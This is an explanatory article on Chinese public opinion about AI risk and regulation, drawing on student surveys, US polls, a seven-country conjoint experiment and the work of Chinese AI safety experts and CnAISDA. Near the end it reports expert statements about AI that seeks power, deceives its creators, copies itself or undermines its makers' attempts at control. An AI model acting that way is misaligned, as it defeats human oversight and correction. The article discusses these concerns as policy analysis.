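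Corvino and Li also found the students very optimistic about AI. They think this optimism, combined with strong support for regulation, suggests a distinct Chinese view of government oversight. But Americans also tend to want regulation, and the students differed from them less on that than on extinction and whether to pause AI development.

### Two campus forums

Corvino and Li recruited students through Treehole (树洞), the name of an online forum at each university that only current students can use. Students who answered between April 18 and 20 received a random amount from 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat. About half of the respondents came from each university. The researchers discarded answers from outside the two universities, and the link to WeChat accounts stopped anyone from answering twice.

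These checks make it likely that the respondents were real students, but the sample wasn't random. Students chose whether to take part, and those interested in AI were probably more willing. Men made up 59.7 percent of the sample. Neither university publishes its ratio of men to women, so Corvino and Li used departmental announcements and blog posts to estimate that 60 percent of students were men. The results may not represent all students at the two universities, and they can't be generalized to students elsewhere.

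Being young may have made the students slightly less optimistic than the public. *Across Generations in the Tech Race* (Shan and Chua, 2025), which uses international survey data, finds that younger Chinese are more cautious than their elders about what science and technology do for society, but still more positive than young people in the United States, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

The answers were anonymous, but the researchers had the students' WeChat IDs and acknowledge that fear of the authorities could have influenced some replies. The researchers were most concerned about the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where most students took a position the government would like. The students seem to have been fairly frank on other subjects. When asked to rank the risks of AI, 26.6 percent of the students put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose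 any other risk. These students may have been thinking of companies rather than the state, but the answer is still awkward in China. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan as one of the few prominent people in China to have challenged AI surveillance.

Translation caused a different problem, because "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, has no common Chinese equivalent. Corvino and Li used *qianyan rengong zhineng* (前沿人工智能), "frontier AI", instead. That phrase suggests the most advanced systems of the day, and a student picturing the chatbots of spring 2024 had less to fear than one picturing machines running the economy.

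### The same questions in the United States

Most of the questions came from American polls. Corvino and Li modeled their survey mainly on a poll of 2,444 adults that the research organization Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023 and weighted to match the US population. They also drew on a poll of 1,000 adult citizens by the polling company YouGov from the same month.

| Question | Chinese students, April 2024 (%) | American adults, April 2023 (%) |
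|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80 yes, 7.5 no | 48 more good, 31 more harm (Rethink Priorities) |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85.3 yes, 6.0 no | 70 yes, 21 no (Rethink Priorities) |
| Pause large-scale AI for six months? | 35.2 for, 43.3 against | 51 for, 25 against (Rethink Priorities) |
| Worried about AI in daily life? | 31.2 worried, 49.1 not | 28 a fair amount or more, 72 little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) |
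| Could AI threaten or end the human race? | 17.3 agree, 63.7 disagree | 44 very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| Will AI become more intelligent than humans? | 50 agree, 32.6 disagree | 67 at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| Where does AI rank among causes of extinction? | Last | Last (Rethink Priorities) |

Two of these rows show hardly any difference between the groups. Neither group worried much about AI from day to day. The students were, if anything, slightly more worried, but this means little because Rethink Priorities asked about negative effects on society as well as on people's own lives, and the students could choose a neutral answer.

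Both groups also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, so the students' ranking isn't evidence that Chinese people are calmer about AI than others. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 4 percent of Americans thought AI was the most likely cause, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. AI's rank depends heavily on the other risks listed. YouGov offered nine causes, and AI came fifth by the share of people at least somewhat concerned, ahead of asteroids, infertility and an alien invasion. When Corvino and Li gave the students a list containing only risks from AI, existential risk received the second most first-place votes, behind surveillance, but fell to third, behind misinformation, when they also counted lower rankings.

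The students and Americans do differ on extinction, but the survey's wording makes the size of the gap uncertain. The published question is about how worried students were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could. Lin, the accountant who sees a one in twenty chance of disaster, might agree that AI could threaten humanity without calling it likely. YouGov asked Americans about both likelihood and concern, and found that 44 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race and 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned about it. The students' 17.3 percent is far lower than either figure.

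Far fewer Americans call extinction likely when the question sets a time limit. Rethink Priorities found that only 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within 10 years. The students' question had no time limit, so YouGov's result is a fairer comparison than these figures, which would make the two countries look similar.

The gap is wider when the students are compared with Americans of a similar age. Among Americans under 30, 60 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, twice the share among those 65 and older. YouGov also found more concern among Americans who often used AI tools than among those who never did. Chinese students are young and tend to use AI a lot, so they would have been among the most worried if they had followed the American pattern.

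The students may have been unworried partly because they doubted AI would ever become powerful enough to be dangerous. Half of them did not agree that it would become more intelligent than humans, and Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI, were more doubtful than those at Peking University. But doubt doesn't fully explain their lack of concern. The other half expected AI to surpass humans, while only 17.3 percent of all students thought it could threaten the human race, so at least 65 percent of those who expected superhuman AI did not agree that it was a threat. Corvino and Li did not ask why, but these students may have thought people would keep control of AI or that it would have no reason to harm anyone.

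### Loss of control

A question about loss of control can get a very different answer from one about extinction. In March 2024, a month before the student survey, 63 percent of respondents to a poll by the state-backed news outlet The Paper agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two thirds of the respondents were under 35, and the poll did not define "loss of control", according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a report by the Beijing organization Concordia AI.

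Some respondents may have been thinking of machines that nobody can switch off, and others of scams and fake videos getting out of hand. It is also easy to agree that something "might" happen. Even so, many young, educated Chinese people seem to think AI could get out of hand without killing everyone, so the student survey doesn't show that they can't imagine it going badly wrong.

### Pausing AI

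In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A year later, Corvino and Li asked students whether they would support pausing large-scale AI systems worldwide for that long. More students opposed a pause than supported it, whereas Americans had supported one by two to one.

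Wording is unlikely to explain this. YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question, and support for a pause was 57 percent when the question mentioned no arguments, 61 percent when it cited the fears raised in the letter and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. The date may explain a little. An earlier YouGov poll, taken soon after the letter came out, had found 69 percent support, so enthusiasm in America may already have been fading. But in September 2026, in a week when warnings about extinction were in the news, 48 percent of Americans still supported a pause on more advanced AI and 31 percent wanted development to continue, according to *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a poll for Politico.

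The students were also younger and more often male than the American public, and in the Rethink Priorities poll men were less supportive of a pause than women. But supporters outnumbered opponents in every American subgroup that Rethink Priorities examined, including men and young adults. The students' opposition to a pause therefore probably reflects more than the makeup of the sample.

Support for stopping work on AI was high, at 35.2 percent, given that 80 percent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. It was also twice the share who thought AI could threaten the human race, so at least half of the supporters must have had some other reason. They may have worried about surveillance or jobs, or thought that governments needed time to catch up.

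The word "worldwide" probably increased support for a pause. If every country pauses, China need not fear falling behind, which is the most obvious Chinese objection to slowing down. The wording also makes the question easier than the one a government would face, because in practice China would have to trust the United States to stop as well. The students seem to have understood how much depends on the other country. When Corvino and Li gave them the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 60.7 percent disagreed and 25.7 percent agreed. A habit of agreeing with pollsters can't explain this majority, since these students rejected the statement.

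### The poll on the pause letter

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research group, had surveyed people about the pause letter within days of its publication. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the answers of 566 people to an online questionnaire that ran until April 4, 2023. Few respondents were typical members of the public, since many worked in AI, 92 percent already knew about large AI models, and 85 percent had used one.

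On the letter's proposal, 27.4 percent supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.7 percent wanted to pause all research on large models. The combined 33 percent is close to the students' 35 percent a year later. A pause was opposed by 30.6 percent, and 29.5 percent thought it would not work.

The American polls did not offer that last answer, which matters because a person can think a pause would be futile and still fear AI. Some Chinese respondents who doubted or opposed the pause called it a show or said nobody could really stop AI development. Others thought large models were overrated and the fears meaningless. Supporters mentioned unemployment, misuse, loss of control, future enslavement and the destruction of the world. So some people in China already found the most extreme dangers plausible in 2023, though the center did not say how many gave each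 reason.

The pause the letter called for would also have required little sacrifice from China. No Chinese company then had a model as strong as GPT-4, so stopping work on anything stronger would have restrained American companies and given Chinese ones time to catch up. Only about a quarter of respondents supported it, though they could have done so for that reason alone. Far fewer supported a pause on all large models, which would have restricted Chinese companies too.

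Of the same 566 respondents, 90.8 percent said an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Corvino and Li quote this figure alongside their own results, but the students were not asked this question.

Among those who opposed a pause, 82.7 percent still wanted mandatory frameworks, compared with 94 percent of everyone else. The published percentages imply that these were 143 of 173 people and 371 of 393. Most opponents of a pause evidently saw rules as a way to continue developing AI rather than a step toward stopping it. The pattern was similar among people who worked on large models. About 46 percent of them opposed a pause and 81 percent supported mandatory frameworks, although the figures suggest that there were only about 70 people in this group.

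### Why people who aren't afraid want regulation

The simplest explanation is that the students wanted rules against harms other than extinction, such as surveillance and misinformation, which were among their leading worries. Corvino and Li asked only whether the Chinese government should regulate AI, not what it should regulate or how strictly, so a student who wanted privacy protected and one who wanted chatbots censored could both say yes.

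Low fear may depend on regulation, as it did for the parents who bought AI toys. Actualno's *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian article based on a September 2026 CNN report, quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia. Su thinks the Chinese public strongly trusts the government to step in if something goes wrong. A student with that trust would worry if she learned that nobody was checking the most powerful models, but one who thinks AI is harmless would not. A survey could tell the two apart by asking how worried students would be if the government did not regulate AI.

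Support for regulation also meant something different in China and the United States. China had regulated AI since 2021, so a student who supported regulation in 2024 was endorsing existing policy and one who opposed it was criticizing that policy, while Americans who wanted a federal agency for AI were asking for something new.

Still, Corvino and Li cite a November 2022 poll in which 82 percent of Americans supported government regulation of AI, three points below the students. Support was lower when American pollsters proposed a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Rethink Priorities found 70 percent in favor, and Monmouth University, using similar wording, found 55 percent. The students might also have been less enthusiastic about a specific agency with the power to keep products off the market.

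Corvino and Li's results don't establish the contrast they draw between China and countries where the people most optimistic about AI usually want the least regulation. Since 80 percent of the students were optimistic and 85.3 percent wanted regulation, at least 65 percent must have held both views, but the optimists could still have been less keen on regulation than their classmates. Rethink Priorities found this pattern in the United States, where optimists were more likely to oppose regulation even though a large majority of the public supported it. The same may be true in China, since opponents of a pause there were less keen on regulation.

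Whether 85.3 percent is high also depends on how often these students want the government to regulate other things. If 95 percent of them wanted regulation of food delivery, private tutoring and video games, 85.3 percent would show an unusual willingness to leave AI unregulated. If only about 50 percent did, it would show a special concern about AI. No published survey seems to supply this baseline, but researchers could easily get it by asking a random half of the students about AI and the other half about an ordinary industry.

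### Since 2024

The student survey is more than two and a half years old. It came before DeepSeek became famous and before most people in China had heard of AI agents. Attitudes in China have changed over similar periods. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences surveyed 4,000 urban internet users in 2019 and 5,000 in 2023, with quotas to match the population of each city. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, report that optimism about AI fell between the two surveys, while agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Fraud may explain more of that rise than fear of extinction does, because the most followed of the recent AI news stories in the 2023 survey, at 49 percent, was about fraudsters using AI.

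American opinion has changed too. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from a poll in February and March 2026, reports that 43 percent of Americans thought AI had been bad for society and 29 percent thought it had been good. Comparing Chinese students in 2024 with Americans in 2026 would confuse a difference between countries with a change over time.

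No later Chinese survey seems to have repeated the extinction question. The survey with respondents closest in age to the students is by the research company GlobeScan, which polled people in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025 for *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026). Among Generation Z, people born from about the late 1990s onward, 13 percent in China called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 40 percent in both the United States and India. The figure was also 13 percent in Italy, and 12 percent in Japan. This suggests that young Chinese people were still relatively calm about AI a year after the student survey. But the question did not specify which dangers, and the published figures exclude people who answered "somewhat serious".

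The best recent evidence on human control is about weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion in nine countries, includes more than 900 people in China who rated statements from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. On average, they agreed fairly strongly (5.49) that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control. But they also considered it appropriate (4.98) for an AI defense system to find and destroy enemy units with no human involved.

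Some of them may have pictured the enemy units as drones, in which case the two answers are compatible. Otherwise, many people supported human control in principle but gave it up when they heard a military reason to do without it. Support for regulating AI could weaken in the same way once a rule has drawbacks. Corvino and Li mentioned no drawbacks in their question, whereas people in a 2025 experiment in seven countries chose between specific rules.

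## A seven-country experiment on AI rules

In December 2025, researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Stockholm University surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed people two proposed AI rules at a time and made them pick one. The 2,036 Chinese respondents cared a good deal about who would write the rules but, on average, very little about whether the rules aimed at safety or at innovation.

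### Choosing between two rules

In a conjoint experiment like this one, a computer assembles each proposal at random from a short menu of features, so researchers can measure the effect of each feature separately. These proposals had three features, each with two versions. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply at either the national or the international level.

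Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and rated every proposal from 1 to 7. Suppose Lin, the accountant in Chengdu, picks an international safety rule written by the government over a national innovation rule written by technology firms. Nobody can tell from that one choice which of the three features decided it. But over many thousands of choices, safety and innovation appear equally often with every combination of the other features, so if safety proposals are chosen more often, their purpose must be the reason.

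The main result for each feature is its marginal mean, the share of proposals with that feature that people chose, averaged over the proposals' other features. Across the seven countries, people chose roughly 56% of safety proposals and 44% of innovation proposals, a gap of about 12 points. If the purpose had made no difference, both figures would be 50%.

The 56 percent figure is a share of choices, not of people. Many of the choices were between two safety proposals or two innovation proposals, so they don't measure which purpose people prefer. The researchers excluded identical pairs, so each proposal could face seven others, three of which had the same purpose. A preference for safety could affect only the other four-sevenths of the choices, and safety must have won about 61 percent of those to produce the published lead. That figure is also a share of choices, and it could come from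 a public that leans mildly toward safety or from a mostly indifferent public with a minority that strongly prefers it.

Respondents also chose the proposal that came first 55.8 percent of the time, so a proposal's position mattered almost as much as its purpose. The order was random, so this preference does not bias the results, but it suggests that many people chose rather casually.

*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) showed that comparisons between groups, such as countries, can mislead when they measure each version of a feature against a baseline version, a common alternative to marginal means. How far the groups seem to agree depends on which version is the baseline. This is much less of a problem when each feature has only two versions, because the two shares must average 50% and the gap between them contains all the information.

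### What Chinese respondents chose

The first column of figures below shows how strongly people agreed, before the experiment, that AI needs regulation. The other columns show gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means people preferred the second option.

| Country | AI requires regulation (average, 1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
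| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| All seven | 5.28 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Support for regulation was highest in China, just ahead of Britain, and also most uniform there. However, Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. The researchers attribute this to habits of answering surveys, which probably also raised China's 5.59. These habits don't affect the other columns, because respondents had to choose between two proposals and couldn't agree with both. After the researchers adjusted for education, income, views of AI and other characteristics, average support for regulation in China was about 0.3 points below Britain's.

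Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government over technology firms, and it held in all three areas. They were also the only ones who preferred national rules to international ones, especially for warfare. This does not necessarily conflict with the survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students, most of whom doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. National rules led by only four points, and a person can want two governments to cooperate while each writes its own rules.

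In China, who would write the rule mattered about eight times as much as what the rule was for. The published estimates imply that Chinese respondents would choose a national innovation rule written by the government in about 57 percent of the comparisons that included it, and a national safety rule written by technology firms in about 47 percent. For Americans, the figures are 43 percent for the government's innovation rule and 57 percent for the firms' safety rule.

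Chinese respondents may still care about preventing harm. Lin trusts the government more than she trusts AI companies, so she could reasonably expect more protection from an innovation rule that officials write than from a safety rule that companies write for themselves. Across all seven countries, safety seemed to matter slightly more when the government would write the rule, but the difference was at most about two points and was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

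Some Chinese respondents may have chosen national, government-made rules because that is what China already has. Others may have thought it was the prudent answer. A conjoint experiment partly hides people's reasons, because any choice could have several, but preferring companies to the government may still feel risky in China. People there can support either safety or innovation without awkwardness, so caution about what to say is less likely to have distorted that comparison.

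### Why a near-even result doesn't prove indifference

The Chinese lean toward safety narrowly misses statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.072. If Chinese people had no preference, about 7 in 100 such surveys would still show a lean at least this large, in one direction or the other, by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant below 5 in 100, but that cutoff is only a convention. Without the weights that adjust the sample to the population, the Chinese lean is significant.

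The 95 percent confidence intervals, which show the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, are more informative. China's runs from just below zero to about 2.7 points, India's from just below zero to 6.2, and the American one from about 15 to 18. Neither China's result nor India's is statistically significant, but India's is much less precise. Few Indians with little schooling answered, so the researchers gave some respondents up to 17 times the average weight. The resulting noise could hide a moderate preference for safety. The Chinese estimate is compatible only with a small average preference or none, and one as large as the American preference would have been unmistakable.

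Strong but opposing opinions can average out to near zero. If half of the Chinese respondents always chose safety and the other half always chose innovation, the marginal means would be 50 and 50, the same as if everyone had chosen at random. Each person faced about five choices in which the purposes differed, so checking whether the same people kept choosing safety would help to tell a divided public from an indifferent one.

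Respondents' mistakes also push results toward 50 percent. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) gave American respondents the same choice twice, a few moments apart. Respondents picked the same option only about three times in four. The researchers infer that around 15 percent of recorded choices are the opposite of what the person prefers. Correcting for that would enlarge every gap by roughly 40 percent. The seven-country lead for safety would rise from 12.5 to nearly 18 points, but China's only from 1.3 to 1.8.

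Chinese respondents are unlikely to have made so many more mistakes than Americans that a lean of American size disappeared from their answers. About 46 percent of their choices would have to be wrong, which is close to the rate expected from random choice. Correcting for that many mistakes would also turn their ten-point preference for government into one of more than 100 points, which is impossible. And 69 percent of the Chinese sample passed a demanding attention test, compared with 57 percent of the Americans.

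### What "safety" meant

Before each set of choices, respondents read a short text about the benefits and dangers of AI in that area. For work, the dangers were lost jobs and disrupted labor markets. For policing, they were bias, excessive policing and privacy violations. For warfare, they were arms races, unclear human responsibility and breaches of international law. Chinese respondents who chose safety in the questions about AI at work may well have been thinking of layoffs.

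None of this is about AI escaping human control. The nearest thing is the mention of weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but an army has decided to use them that way. The experiment therefore can't show how many people find loss of control plausible, since someone who thinks the idea absurd could still choose safety all nine times.

The experiment tests whether people back rules and, more loosely, whether they would put safety ahead of innovation. No proposal specified how much it would slow AI development, so respondents had to guess whether a rule to strengthen safety would slow it a great deal or not at all. To find out whether people would accept slower development, researchers could add a feature such as "new models would reach the public a year later" and vary the length of the delay. The delay at which people stopped preferring safety would measure how much they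 were willing to give up for it.

Translation may have made the choice even less clear. The Chinese version probably used *anquan* for "safety", which can also mean "security". In questions about policing and war, some respondents may have understood it as security against criminals or enemies, though the words "against AI harms" make that less likely. Some Chinese respondents may also have seen innovation in weapons as a way to strengthen national security, and so associated both options with *anquan*.

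### Optimists and elites

Across the seven countries, people who saw AI as a risk favored safety much more than people who saw it as an opportunity. Chinese respondents were the most likely to see it as an opportunity, which fits their slight preference for safety.

Support for regulation correlated only weakly with seeing AI as a risk (0.11) and with trust in the government (0.06). With other characteristics held equal, people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity supported regulation a little more than those who saw neither an opportunity nor a risk, but less than those who saw a risk. So optimists don't generally resist rules, but they care less about whether the rules are for safety. If the same holds within China, it would help explain why so many students were unafraid of AI but still wanted the government to regulate it.

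In a nationally representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026, *Beyond Risk Reduction*) found that people with a generally trusting stance toward AI perceived more benefits from it but also more risks. A habit of agreeing with survey statements might produce that pattern, but it would not so easily explain why people who considered AI benevolent perceived less risk. Trust in AI's good intentions may therefore reduce concern more than a general readiness to trust it does.

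In the Swedish experiment, the researchers also made a comparison they had not planned in advance, between 1,632 elites and 6,446 other people. The elites had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, and the others had none of the three. Safety's lead was 8.5 points smaller among the elites, and government's lead over technology firms was 8.6 points larger.

The comparison between elites and ordinary people pools all seven countries, so it doesn't establish that educated Chinese, who are more likely to advise the government or build AI, care less about safety than ordinary Chinese do. India and China had the largest shares of high earners in the survey and the smallest leans toward safety. If they supplied many of the elites, part of the apparent gap between classes could be a gap between countries.

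The question matters for the Chinese result because 46 percent of that sample had a university degree or expected to get one. The weights were too mild to bring this share close to the true proportion of graduates in China. If Chinese graduates do care less about safety than other Chinese people, the experiment understates the country's overall preference for safety.

### Who delivers the warning

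A Chinese experiment from April 2026, smaller than the Swedish researchers' study, varied who warns the public about AI rather than what a rule would do and who would write it. Meijuan Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an online study in which 635 Chinese adults each had to look for 40 seconds at an imitation post from the social network Weibo about a risk of AI. The post attributed the warning to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI itself. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", perhaps meaning something like a car crash or a hidden bias.

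Participants reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. They also rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. Zhang released the data and a description of the design in June 2026 but has not yet reported findings.

That result could help show whose warnings Chinese people would take seriously. In the survey on genetically modified food, scientists persuaded somewhat more people than the Ministry of Agriculture did, but both were reassuring people, and a scientist who warns about AI may have a different effect. If posts from scientists were more credible than identical posts from the government, people would be responding to more than official authority. If only the government's posts were credible, public concern would depend heavily on what officials chose to say.

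The experiment can detect only fairly large effects. About 53 people saw each of the post's twelve versions and about 106 saw each source, so the experiment could easily miss a difference between two sources of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. Every version also contained a warning, so no group read something unrelated. A fall in trust after reading might therefore partly come from asking people the same question twice, although comparisons between the sources would still be fair. Spending 40 seconds on a post from an anonymous "scientist" is also a weak substitute for hearing a famous Chinese researcher say in public that AI could escape human control.

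## The scientists and advisers who take catastrophic risk seriously

Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, had already given such a warning at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He said people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Yao is an establishment figure whose institute at Tsinghua University supplies talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups, and President Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter.

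Seven months later, Yao and several other well-connected experts had set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to national AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls CnAISDA a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophe, but says this group holds a minority position in Chinese AI policy, which concentrates on development.

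### What each of them fears

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has been especially explicit about catastrophic risk. In 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and that people had given superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at everything, no practical reason to protect them. He later said it would see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. These remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, so it has good reason to collect the most alarming remarks.

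Zeng also accepts slower development, which is the most demanding part of receptiveness. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", is an interview in which he explains to a People's Daily commentator why safety should be the top priority.

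Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet and runs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, usually talks about institutions. MIRI lists him among those worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes only his complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented. A 2024 article in the journal Science is better evidence of his concern. In it, he, Yao and many others warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

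Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads Tsinghua's center for international security. When CnAISDA launched, she wrote in the South China Morning Post about AI's current and possible future dangers, and urged the great powers to keep cooperating on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, thinks that releasing ever stronger open models could end in catastrophe. Fu concedes that they may be easier to misuse but argues that openness helps people find their faults. Her position suits Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open models. It is harder to reconcile with a fear of losing control of AI, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

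Many of the group's joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. Each dialogue produced a public statement. The table uses the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

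| Signed the statement | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Xue Lan | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Beijing statement made the most demanding proposal, a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction. Its signatories endorsed limits on what companies may build, which go much further than a rule about labeling deepfakes. They included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

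The signatories in Shanghai went further, writing that some existing systems can already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt mainly with more immediate threats. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement that focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead.

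### From Bletchley to Paris

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and invited China despite objections at home. The Chinese delegates signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the summit, and some of China's leading AI thinkers began to want one for China.

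Singer and colleagues reconstruct what happened next from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research center, and several Chinese panelists liked the idea. A month later the Party leadership made AI safety supervision an official goal, and several groups seem to have started competing for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, presented a slide at the United Nations in September about a similarly named network, and later led a safety institute for the city of Beijing.

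Because CnAISDA was a network, the government did not have to choose among existing institutions. Canada, France and India had also spread the job across several. CnAISDA's members included Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. The launch document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

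CnAISDA's name suits two audiences, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. In its first months, the association's website was only in English.

CnAISDA has very little money or authority of its own. In 2025 it had no separate budget, staff or research teams, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, still describes it as a network of people employed by other institutions. Some of its members test AI models, but the association itself doesn't, and nothing suggests it could order a company to delay a release. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

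CnAISDA gained some standing at home in July 2025, when it ran the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference. An official from China's powerful economic planning agency confirmed there that CnAISDA had government support, which until then only its own leaders had claimed. The session also produced a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Its signatories promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the text never defines them. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

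Companies' published safety tests suggest that these promises have had a limited effect. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by September 15, 2026. Only nine models had results by the day of launch. Companies may have run tests privately, and the total includes models from as far back as 2021, when few models anywhere were dangerous enough to need safety tests. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. The nine companies include Zhipu (now Z.AI) and ByteDance, whose executives signed the Beijing statement.

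### Experts who rank the danger lower

CAICT, a member of CnAISDA, has given loss of control a fairly low priority. In November 2025 it published a report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report rated chatbot data leaks a medium priority because they do limited harm but happen often. It rated loss of control "medium-low" because it would be extremely severe but was unlikely in the near term and would require technology that was still immature. The report still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

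CAICT therefore agrees with Yao about the size of the harm but disagrees about how soon to act. Its ranking also depends on how it combined its three measures. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen this year and would do one unit of harm, while loss of control has one chance in ten thousand and would do a million units. The expected harm is 1 for the leak and 100 for loss of control, so a planner who multiplied severity by likelihood would put loss of control first. CAICT must either think the chance is far smaller than that or care more about what regulators can usefully do now. Focusing on what regulators can do now is reasonable for a think tank that writes standards and tests products, but it delays work on the largest harms.

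Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement four months before the report came out, so CAICT contributed to both the warning and the low ranking. A person can believe that AI might escape control and still think fraud and data leaks should come first. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had also warned at the World AI Conference that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the November report did not discuss this.

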